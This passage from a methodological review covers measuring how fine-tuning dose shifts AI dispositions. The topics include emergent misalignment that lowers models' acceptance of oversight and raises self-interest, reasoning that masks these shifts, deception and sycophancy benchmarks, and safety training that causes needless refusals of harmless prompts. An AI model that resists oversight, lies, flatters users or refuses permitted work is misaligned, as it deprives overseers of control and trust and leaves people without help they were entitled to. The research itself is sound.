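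To check this judge, Kaplan labeled only 20 replies by hand, and an AI assistant labeled those and 40 more. The judge agreed with these labels 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. It had trouble with replies that misread the question, which it put into one of the categories anyway. Excluding such replies removed about a quarter or more of Llama's data but changed the main results little. Kaplan also had a second judge grade many of the answers from 1 to 7, and it also found the large shifts in self-interest.

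Kaplan compared each model with the one trained only on correct advice, rather than with the original. Training on correct medical advice alone cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 with reasoning off. A comparison with the original models would have included that drop in the measured effect of training on harmful answers.

### How small a change the test can detect

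To see how much the scores moved by chance, Kaplan ran a null test. Every model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Over 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero once for oversight and never for harmful requests.

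This null test covers only the randomness in answering and scoring, so Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with a second random seed. The results agreed within their intervals. Moving the unmodified model to a different server shifted its score by up to about 3 points, so a difference of that size between models run on different servers is weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

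The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so 180 prompts contain much less information than 180 separate questions would. Kaplan's confidence intervals allow for this. To compute them, Kaplan draws 30 questions at random from the 30, with repeats allowed, keeps all six wordings of each, and recalculates the difference between two models. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Treating all the answers as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three. Kaplan points out that Betley and colleagues' original evaluation of emergent misalignment, which had eight questions, had only eight independent items however many answers they sampled.

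Both models in each comparison answered the same questions, which removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems. Comparing two models' overall scores on this test can reliably detect a gap only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each problem, lowers that minimum to 2 to 4 points.

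Every point on a dose-response curve is measured against the same reference model, so if that model happens to answer unusually well, every dose looks worse. In an earlier study by Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), the compared versions shared about half of the variance in their scores when the reference model answered each prompt once. Averaging two reference answers cut the shared portion to 12%.

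Kaplan used the intervals to calculate the smallest detectable change, which is 2.8 standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. At the usual 5% level, a change counts as real when its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments would miss it. For 80% of experiments to find it, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8.

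For self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. For oversight it was about 5 to 11 points, and for harmful requests 11 to 23. Much of the difference comes from the models' initial rates of aligned answers. If a model gives an aligned answer with probability p, the variance of a single yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 for Qwen with reasoning on, at about 95% aligned, and 0.23 for Llama, at about 63%.

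Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. To detect a 5-point change in self-interest in the noisier settings, Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. Differences between very low rates are even harder to detect, since telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

Kaplan attributes only 2% to 16% of the noise to the judge and concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. This need not contradict Messing, who measured something different. Kaplan had the same judge score the same answers twice under the same instructions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that such repetition captures only the judge's randomness, not the effect of how the scoring instruction is worded. It also doesn't show how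 a different judge would have scored the answers. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it scores both models, but this holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both.

### One dataset, several curves

The table shows the change in the aligned rate, in percentage points, relative to the model trained only on correct advice. Kaplan did not train Llama at 25% or 50%.

| Harmful share of answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
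|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning off | −5 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −43 |
| Oversight acceptance, Qwen, reasoning off | −2 | −3 | −10 | −20 | −17 |
| Self-interest, Qwen, reasoning on | 0 | −1 | −1 | −9 | −12 |
| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −19 | −26 | −31 |

The fall of 5 points at 25% is within the noise, as are the oversight figures below 75%.

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to tolerate a training set that was three-quarters harmful. Kaplan estimated that the test could have missed a change of at most about 3 points in either direction. But when Kaplan turned reasoning off, the same trained parameters scored 30 points lower on self-interest. Harmful training first visibly changed the model at a dose of 90% with reasoning on and 50% with reasoning off. Reporting either figure without the setting would mislead readers about how much harmful data the model could tolerate.

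Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run at 75% harmful, self-interest was down 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to reduce the drop, though the effect was smaller and less certain. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Kaplan found little sign of a model reasoning its way to a bad aim and then hiding it, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

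How a researcher treats unfinished answers can also affect the result. The fine-tuned Qwen models often ran out of tokens before answering, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. In a later experiment, answers that followed the longest reasoning looked somewhat more misaligned, so discarding the unfinished attempts probably hid part of the change.

The two dispositions also responded differently to the same training data. With 50% harmful data and reasoning off, self-interest worsened by 15 points while oversight acceptance barely moved. A developer who tested only oversight would have judged that dose safe. Averaging over many dispositions can also hide the damage. In a preliminary run covering seven of them, the overall score fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study because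 a disposition chosen for its large effect in one run usually shows a smaller one in the next. With the new questions, the estimated drop was 12 points.

The two curves clearly differ in height, but they may have the same shape. With linear interpolation between the measured doses, the self-interest curve reaches half of its total fall at about 60% harmful and the oversight curve at about 70%, but the oversight figures are too noisy to separate those two doses. The smaller fall on oversight also doesn't prove that acceptance of oversight is harder to change. The questions may have been easier, and a fall in percentage points depends on the starting rate, which scales such as log-odds try to correct for.

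These were side effects of training on bad medical advice, which was not intended to make the models self-interested. The curves therefore show how much unrelated harmful data it takes to damage a disposition, which may be quite different from how many examples it takes to instill one deliberately. Kaplan's questions also looked like tests, which models can often recognize and may respond to differently, although the questions that looked most like tests did not show larger or smaller shifts than the others.

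### Gains that disappeared

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to instill dispositions directly, by training small models to check their own work, admit uncertainty and take correction. After fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on 1,085 examples, Sadasivan drafted a paper reporting gains of 33.9 points on a judged test of awareness of uncertainty and 15.3 points on a coding test. A second check before release showed that both gains were false.

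The coding test had cut answers off at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model solved 36% of the problems and the trained one 28%, so the trained model's gain of 15.3 points became a loss of 8. The other gain came from the judge's instructions, which differed between the two models and led the judge to treat hedging phrases as good calibration whether or not they fit. With identical instructions, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

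A null test like Kaplan's would not have caught the judging error, because it uses the same scoring for both sets of answers. To catch it, Sadasivan would have had to score the untrained model's answers with both procedures. Any difference between the two scores would have come from the procedures.

Training taught the model to write self-correcting phrases like "let me reconsider", but when Sadasivan told it that its first answer was wrong, it recovered in only 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the original model. Sadasivan calls this "self-correction theater". A test of deference needs a similar follow-up to check whether the model acts on a correction after agreeing to it.

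Sadasivan then tried other methods and models of up to about 2.3 billion parameters, but none improved a disposition without harming the content of the answers. This is discouraging for very small models, but it is weaker evidence about larger models or better data. In one case, 89% of the training answers were essays, and the model then wrote essays when asked for code.

One of those later attempts nearly produced another false positive. Sadasivan trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.68 in cross-validation on the original 100 prompts, above the threshold set for success. On 193 newly written prompts of the same kind, it scored 0.52.

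## Drawing a curve and comparing two curves

An experiment with five doses gives five response rates. A developer usually wants to know how many examples would bring deference to 90%, say, or whether kindness would take twice as many, and the five rates may not show this directly. To find out, researchers fit a curve to the points or reduce them to a single number. The choice matters because two reasonable summaries of the same results can rank two dispositions in opposite orders.

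### The usual curve

The standard dose-response curve is S-shaped when the dose is on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width. Its formula is

p(n) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (D/n)^h).

Here n is the dose, p(n) is the response and the floor is the starting rate. D is the half-maximal dose, at which the response is halfway from floor to ceiling. The exponent h sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the distance between floor and ceiling takes an 81-fold increase in dose if h is 1, ninefold if h is 2 and threefold if h is 4.

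*Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) describes curves of this family as by far the most widely used. It also distinguishes relative from absolute effective doses, and describes absolute ones as more relevant to yes-or-no responses. The half-maximal dose is relative. It is the dose that gives 80% for a disposition that rises from 60% to 100%, and 40% for one that rises from 20% to 60%. Two dispositions with the same half-maximal dose can therefore be at very different levels at that dose.

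A few small doses may not be enough to determine the formula's four unknowns. Suppose a researcher trains models on 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples, and that the floor is 0 and h is 1. With a ceiling of 100% and D = 1,000, the responses would be 1.0%, 2.9%, 9.1% and 23.1%. With a ceiling of 60% and D = 500, they would be 1.2%, 3.4%, 10.0% and 22.5%. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point at each of these doses, and even the most precise of Kaplan's tests could miss a change of 3 points. Yet one half-maximal dose is twice the other, and only the first disposition could ever reach 80%. The researcher could tell the curves apart by adding one larger dose, but not by fitting them more carefully. At 10,000 examples, the responses would be 91% and 57%.

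The curve also cannot fall after rising. Training past a certain point sometimes makes a model worse, as O'Neill and colleagues found when they repeated data. When that happens, the fitted ceiling describes a plateau that doesn't exist.

### When one ratio describes two curves

Three invented traits each have a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Trait A has D = 400 and h = 1, trait B has D = 800 and h = 1, and trait C has D = 800 and h = 2. The table shows how many examples each trait needs.

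| Response | Trait A | Trait B | Trait C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 50% | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 3,600 | 7,200 | 2,400 |

B always needs twice as many examples as A, so "A is twice as easy to train as B" fully describes the difference. For A and C, the ratio depends on the target. C needs four times as many examples as A to reach 20%, twice as many to reach 50%, the same number to reach 80% and two-thirds as many to reach 90%. A researcher who compared only the half-maximal doses would conclude that C is half as easy to train as A, which is wrong for a developer who needs 90%.

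In pharmacology, the potency ratio of two drugs is the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* explains that this ratio is constant only when rescaling the dose makes the two curves identical. On a logarithmic dose axis, rescaling shifts every point on a curve sideways by the same distance, so such curves are parallel. S-shaped curves that start from zero meet this condition only if they have equal ceilings and equal values of h, which the paper describes as a central but rare case.

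Drug testers check that two curves are parallel before they report a ratio. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, the statisticians had to show that two curves had equivalent ceilings, ranges and slopes before they estimated a relative potency. A vaccine test in *Development of an In Vitro Test Method* required the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes to lie between 0.67 and 1.50, and the interval for the ratio of the ceilings between 0.50 and 2.00. Traits A and C would fail the slope requirement because one curve is twice as steep as the other.

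The vaccine researchers had earlier used a weaker check, in which two curves passed if their slopes were similar and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. Noisy data pass that check easily but fail the later rule, because they give wide intervals. Most fine-tuning experiments test few doses and would probably fail the later rule too. Their results can still support a comparison at particular response levels, such as 20%, 50% and 80%, but not a general claim that one disposition takes a fixed number of times more training than another.

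### Criteria, areas and equivalent examples

The simplest way to summarize results without fitting a curve is to choose a target and report the smallest dose that reaches it. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) recommend this over comparing results at a fixed dose in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Their experiment on handwritten digits shows why. They trained small classifiers on three kinds of input: features from a network trained on photographs, features from a network trained on the digits without labels, and raw pixels. They scored each classifier by its loss, which is lower when the classifier gives the right answers higher probabilities.

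With 60 labeled examples, the digit network's features gave the lowest loss, at 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the photograph network's features and 1.54 for raw pixels. With 31,936 examples, the digit features gave the highest loss, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the photograph features and 0.10 for the pixels. To reach a loss of 0.1, the photograph features needed 3,395 examples and the pixels needed 31,936. The digit features had not reached it by then, so their result is "more than 31,936", which is more useful than a ranking based on too little data.

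Whitney and colleagues also propose a measure called surplus description length, which takes account of the route to the target. If L(i) is the loss after i examples and ε is the target loss, then

surplus description length = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε).

The sum is the total amount by which the loss exceeds the target, added over every dataset size until the loss reaches the target. In information theory, it is the extra message length needed to encode the right answers using the model as it learns, compared with using a finished model with loss ε. A researcher could do something similar with response rates by adding up the shortfall below 80%. Traits A and C both reach 80% at 1,600 examples, but the total shortfall is about 324 for A and 566 for C, because C stays at low rates for longer. This difference matters if people will use the model before training is complete. Otherwise, the number of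 examples needed to reach 80% is enough.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, converted the area between two curves into a number of examples. They fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter model on classification tasks in two ways, either adding a generic classifier or phrasing the task as a sentence with a missing word. They measured the area between the two curves over the range of accuracies that both reached, then divided it by the height of that range. This gives the average horizontal distance between the curves, in examples. Phrasing the task as a sentence was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth about −420, meaning the generic classifier needed fewer examples.

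This average is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the band. Between 20% and 80%, trait A needs about 334 fewer examples than trait C on average. Extending the band to 95% cuts that advantage to about 56, because C needs far fewer examples than A at the top of the wider band. For each dataset size, Le Scao and Rush plotted the best result at that size or any smaller one, so their curves could never fall. That is reasonable for a developer who can keep the best model, but it would hide any harm from additional training.

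*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods of controlling a model's behavior, defines sample efficiency as the share of a method's full-data improvement that a smaller dataset recovers. This measure doesn't reflect the size of the improvement, so a method that gains 3 points from a tenth of the data and 4 from all of it scores 75%, the same as one that gains 30 and 40.

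### Drift magnitude and drift time

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used two measures to summarize the values that models express during training. They adapted 550 test questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

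Drift magnitude is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its average probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps the model takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest probability it reaches. A drift magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means the probability of a stance rose by 38 percentage points over the stage and came within the 95% confidence interval of its peak after 9% of the steps.

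Those figures are for neutral answers on immigration when Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. When they used Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. The datasets explain much of the difference. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was designed to teach political values.

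Preference optimization on two standard datasets then moved the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, and most were, but one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style rather than stance. To test this, they generated pairs of answers with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. DPO on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred, and raised opposition by 46 points when the opposing answers were. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalizes departures from the starting model, moved the same stances by 0 and 8 points. The number of preference pairs is therefore a poor measure of dose unless the two answers in each pair differ in the disposition.

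Drift time also needs careful interpretation because it is a fraction of a run. If Bhatia and colleagues had trained for twice as long and the stance had peaked at the same step, the drift time would have halved without the model learning any faster. They trained on about 256,000 WildChat conversations for three epochs, so 9% of the run is about 69,000 conversations. They saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, or about 8% of the run, so the change may have come much earlier than the checkpoints show. The learning rate was also highest near the start, which favors early change regardless of the data.

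A noisier test also shortens drift time, because a wider confidence interval is easier to enter. Drift time can be above zero even when training has no net effect. It was 0.34 in the PPO run that moved support for immigration by 0 points.

### Unequal starting rates

Base models already show some dispositions more than others. Suppose that before training, a model defers on 60% of the deference prompts but gives the kind answer on only 20% of the kindness prompts. Suppose also that training works equally well on both dispositions, with every 1,000 examples adding 1 to the log-odds of the right answer.

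The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are −1.39 at 20%, 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 1.39 at 80%. Adding 1 takes kindness from −1.39 to −0.39, which is a rate of 40.5%, and deference from 0.41 to 1.41, which is 80.3%. (This is a simpler rule than the S-shaped curve. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, that curve adds the same amount of log-odds for every doubling of the dose.) The same experiment then gives these results:

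| Summary | Kindness, from 20% | Deference, from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds gained after 1,000 examples | 1 | 1 |
| Percentage points gained | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| New rate as a multiple of the old | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Share of the gap closed | 26% | 51% |
| Examples to get halfway to 100% | 1,790 | 980 |
| Examples to reach 80% | 2,770 | 980 |

The share of the gap closed is the rise divided by the largest possible rise. Kindness could have risen by 80 points and deference by only 40, so nearly equal rises close very different shares of the gap. A researcher who expects deference to be easier to train could cite the last three rows, and one who expects it to be harder could cite the doubling of the kindness score.

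Even the near-tie in percentage points depends on the dose. The next 1,000 examples would add 24.4 points to kindness but only 11.4 to deference, which is nearing its maximum.

### Differences that vanish on another scale

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. If recall falls further in one condition, that does not necessarily mean people forget faster there, because the experimenter measures the probability of recall, not the information in memory, and the two need not rise in proportion. Loftus drew several plausible curves relating the two and applied them to the same four recall rates. Forgetting was faster in that condition under some curves, equally fast under one, and slower under another.

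When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians call it an interaction. "Training raises deference more than it raises kindness" describes an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example, which they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometer trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The two changes are the same size when measured as speed, but not when measured as travel time. They also reviewed 66 significant interactions from a year of articles in a psychology journal and judged that all but four could disappear on some other scale.

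If two curves cross, the interaction remains under any rescaling of the vertical axis that keeps higher rates higher. The curves for traits A and C cross, since A has the higher rate at 400 examples (50% versus 20%) and C has the higher rate at 3,200 (94% versus 89%).

This protection assumes that the same rescaling applies to both curves, which is doubtful for two dispositions with separate tests. Harder kindness questions would lower the kindness curve without moving the deference curve, and that alone could create or remove a crossing. If each test can have its own scale, the only vertical difference that rescaling can't remove is a difference in direction, where the same training raises one disposition and lowers the other. Kaplan's two unequal curves both fell, so they don't differ in this way.

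The number of examples needed to reach a target depends on how hard the questions are, but not on the scale used for the response. The dose that brings a response to 80%, for example, also brings its log-odds to 1.39. The area between two curves does change with the scale. Le Scao and Rush note that giving more weight to gains near the top would increase the advantage of phrasing on some tasks and reduce it on others.

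### Thresholds that come from the scoring

A scoring rule can also change the shape of a single curve. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden gains in ability reported at certain model sizes came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the score is about q^L. With L = 5, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady progress on each token produces a curve that rises slowly and then steeply.

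"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that, of the abilities claimed to appear suddenly in larger models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Rescoring GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens turned the jumps into smooth improvements. Small test sets also made improvement look sudden, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

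The same can happen with dispositions. Suppose a deference test requires the model to stop work, leave its files alone, report what it has done, hand over control and not argue, while a kindness test requires only one kind remark. If training improves each act at the same pace, and the acts are independent, deference will seem to appear late and suddenly, while kindness will rise from the start. The fitted curves would have different values of h, and the researcher could think the dispositions differ when only the scoring rules do. Scoring the five acts separately would reveal the cause.

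Always taking the model's most likely answer creates a threshold of its own. If the probability of deferring on a prompt rises from 45% to 55%, the most likely answer switches from defiance to deference and the score for that prompt jumps from 0 to 1. Sampling many answers would show the 10-point rise.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two exams stayed flat until the models' pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even under continuous scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would fall below their cutoff, although the rise from 20% to 90% is plainly a jump. Both objections concern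 abilities that models gain in pretraining, so they don't show that dispositions jump during fine-tuning. They are still a good reason to check a sudden rise under a second score before dismissing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such checks for any claim of emergence.

Averaging over random seeds can have the opposite effect and make sudden changes look like a smooth curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition fell into separate clusters of success and failure depending on the seed, even when scored on a continuous scale. If half the runs at some dose almost always defer and the other half almost never do, the average is about 50%, but no model defers half the time. A larger dose may then make each run more likely to produce a deferential model, rather than making every model somewhat more deferential. Plotting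 each run as a separate point helps distinguish the two cases.

### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right scale when every failure is about equally bad. If operators send 1,000 shutdown requests, a 20-point rise in the acceptance rate means the model accepts about 200 more, whether the rate started at 20% or 60%. Points are a poor scale for judging how easily a model learns, because a disposition that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points.

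The share of the gap closed suits a developer who wants to know what fraction of the failures training has removed, and some experiments that cover many traits report it. It is also a fair measure of learning if each additional example fixes the same fraction of the remaining failures. Calculating it requires knowing the true ceiling. If a tenth of the deference prompts are so ambiguous that no model could score above 90%, a rise from 60% to 80% closes two-thirds of the available gap, rather than half, as it would with a ceiling of 100%. The measure also magnifies noise near the ceiling. If a disposition starts at 95% and the ceiling is 100%, an error of 3 points is 60% of the gap.

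Log-odds have the best theoretical basis on a single prompt with two possible answers. A language model computes a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so training that shifts this difference by a fixed amount changes the log-odds by that same amount, whatever the starting rate.

That argument weakens once a researcher averages over prompts. Two models might both defer on 50% of a test, one because it has a 50% chance of deferring on every prompt, and the other because it has a 99% chance on half of the prompts and a 1% chance on the rest. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every prompt takes the first model from 50% to 73%, but the second only to about 51%, so the same amount of learning looks more than twenty times as large in the first. Researchers who use log-odds should therefore check the starting rate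 on each prompt. They also need enough answers, because a perfect score has infinite log-odds, and a rise from 99% to 99.9% is larger in log-odds than a rise from 20% to 60%.

For budgeting, the number of examples needed to reach a target rate is usually the best summary, since a developer who needs 95% deference has to pay for all of those examples. A high starting rate lowers this number, which is appropriate for a budget but makes the number a poor measure of how readily the model learns the disposition.

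A researcher interested in learning can instead measure both dispositions over the same range. In the invented example, kindness takes about 1,790 examples to reach 60%, where deference started, and about 980 more to reach 80%. Deference also takes about 980 examples to get from 60% to 80%, so the apparent difference came entirely from the starting rates. In a real experiment, this comparison assumes that a model trained up to 60% is equivalent to one that started there. That may be false, because the earlier training may have fixed the model's responses to the easiest prompts and left the hardest.

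## What fine-tuning studies find for harmlessness, honesty and deference

Few published studies measure how harmlessness, honesty or deference changes with the amount of training data, which makes the three hard to compare. The best data are on harmlessness, where studies have tested several amounts on several models. For honesty, researchers have mostly measured how much bad data it takes to damage the trait or how much good data it takes to repair it. For deference, no published study appears to vary the number of examples that teach a model to accept correction or shutdown, so the evidence comes from related behaviors.

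### Harmlessness and needless refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions with answers. Most of the safety examples were refusals, such as declining to give a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures for four epochs, then used a separate model to score how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were on several sets of malicious requests.

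Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Adding 2,000 safety examples to a training set of 20,000 lengthens a full run by only 10%, so extra training steps probably explain little of the reduction.

The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

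Bianchi and colleagues also tested models on 50 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of them.

Meta ran a larger version of this experiment for *Llama 2* (2023). Each run used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. Safety scores rose as safety data was added while helpfulness scores stayed level, although Meta's own reward models produced both scores. Needless refusals also rose. The model trained on all the safety data needlessly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts but a much higher share of 210 borderline prompts, such as "give me a recipe for Christmas Crack", so the measured rate depends heavily on which prompts are used.

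Smaller models seem to need more safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to reach comparable safety. This fits Solaiman and Dennison's suggestion that larger models need fewer examples.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes safety fine-tuning that blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some tests but also makes models refuse harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of this needless refusal to how the training answers are written. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 general examples combined with 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. The safety answers came in three forms: a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", a reason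 why the request is harmful, or both.

No model complied more than 12% of the time on two sets of plainly harmful requests, whatever the dose or form. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (higher is better).

| Safety examples | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 37% | 36% | 35% |
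| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 71% | 70% |

The harmlessness curve is already flat at the smallest dose, 256 examples, so the half-maximal dose must be lower, but this experiment can't show how much lower. The curve for needless refusals depends on the form of the answers. Using eight times as many examples cut compliance with harmless prompts by two-thirds when the answers were only stock refusals, but hardly changed it when they gave only reasons.

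Length does not explain the advantage of reasons, since cutting each reason to its first sentence gave 74% at the smallest dose. But reasons don't always prevent the decline. With reasons alone, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 65% at 256 examples to 54% at 2,048.

Part of the decline may come from the share of safety examples in the training set rather than their number. Kim and Kim always used 1,024 general examples, so safety examples made up 20% of the smallest training set and 67% of the largest. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, the share never exceeded about 9%.

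Harder tests also show that 256 examples did not teach Llama to refuse reliably. Llama trained on reasons alone complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, one of the two plainly harmful sets. It complied with 25% of those in HarmBench and 17% in WildJailbreak, which Kim and Kim used to test resistance to adversarial requests. Hundreds of examples are therefore enough for plainly harmful requests, but the published curves do not show how many are needed for adversarial ones.

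### Not lying

Honesty includes at least three traits: not lying, which means not contradicting what the model otherwise treats as true; admitting ignorance; and avoiding sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. These traits need separate tests because a model that never lies may still guess confidently when it should say "I don't know".

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested lying with the MASK benchmark. The model first answers a neutral question, which establishes what it believes. It then faces a situation that rewards saying something else, such as selling a product it has reason to think is harmful. The honesty score measures how often the model's statements still match that belief.

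In one study, researchers fine-tuned two models on 10,000 ordinary instructions mixed with bad medical advice. About 100 examples of bad advice, equal to 1% of the ordinary data, cut the honesty score of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by 25%, or about 15 points, from the untouched model's score of about 59 out of 100. The resulting score was more than 30% lower than that of a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary instructions.

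The detailed scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are harder to interpret. The columns are three parts of MASK, covering direct factual questions, requests for disinformation and questions about statistics.

| Training data | Facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 48 | 48 | 71 |
| Ordinary instructions only | 63 | 42 | 29 |
| With 1% bad advice | 50 | 29 | 29 |
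| With 2% | 43 | 28 | 19 |
| With 5% | 44 | 28 | 24 |
| With 10% | 39 | 39 | 18 |
| With 20% | 34 | 27 | 16 |
| With 30% | 36 | 29 | 22 |

The paper's text reports an 8% decline for Llama when 1% of the training data was bad advice. But on factual questions, that model scored slightly higher than the model before fine-tuning. It scored 12 points lower than the model trained only on ordinary instructions, which is the better comparison, as it was in Kaplan's study. By that comparison, the first 100 bad examples caused nearly half of the largest drop on factual questions and most of the drop on disinformation.

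On statistics, ordinary instructions alone lowered the score from 71 to 29, and adding 1% bad advice made no further difference. The scores are also noisy. The disinformation score rises from 28 at 5% bad advice to 39 at 10%, then falls to 27 at 20%, which is hard to explain by the amount of bad advice.

Noise is a bigger problem in Hu and colleagues' other test, DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own written reasoning. They conclude that Llama becomes clearly more deceptive at about 30% bad advice, and Qwen at only 2%. But Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad advice, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. With about 180 test scenarios, the standard error of each rate is around 3 points, so the peak at 30% could easily be chance. Qwen's rise at 2% is even smaller, from 18.9% to 22.8%.

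Like Kaplan's curves, these results measure damage from unrelated data, so they don't show how many examples of honest behavior it would take to make a dishonest model honest.

### Not flattering

DeceptionBench includes a set of sycophancy scenarios, and Hu and colleagues' results on it come close to a dose-response curve for flattery. They simulated therapy conversations in which users rated the model's replies. Some users were biased, which meant that, unlike the benign users, they wanted support for an unhealthy choice such as a return to heavy drinking. They therefore tended to rate the model higher when it agreed with them. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 best-rated conversations.

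| Share of biased users | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 23% | 28% | 28% | 37% | 37% |

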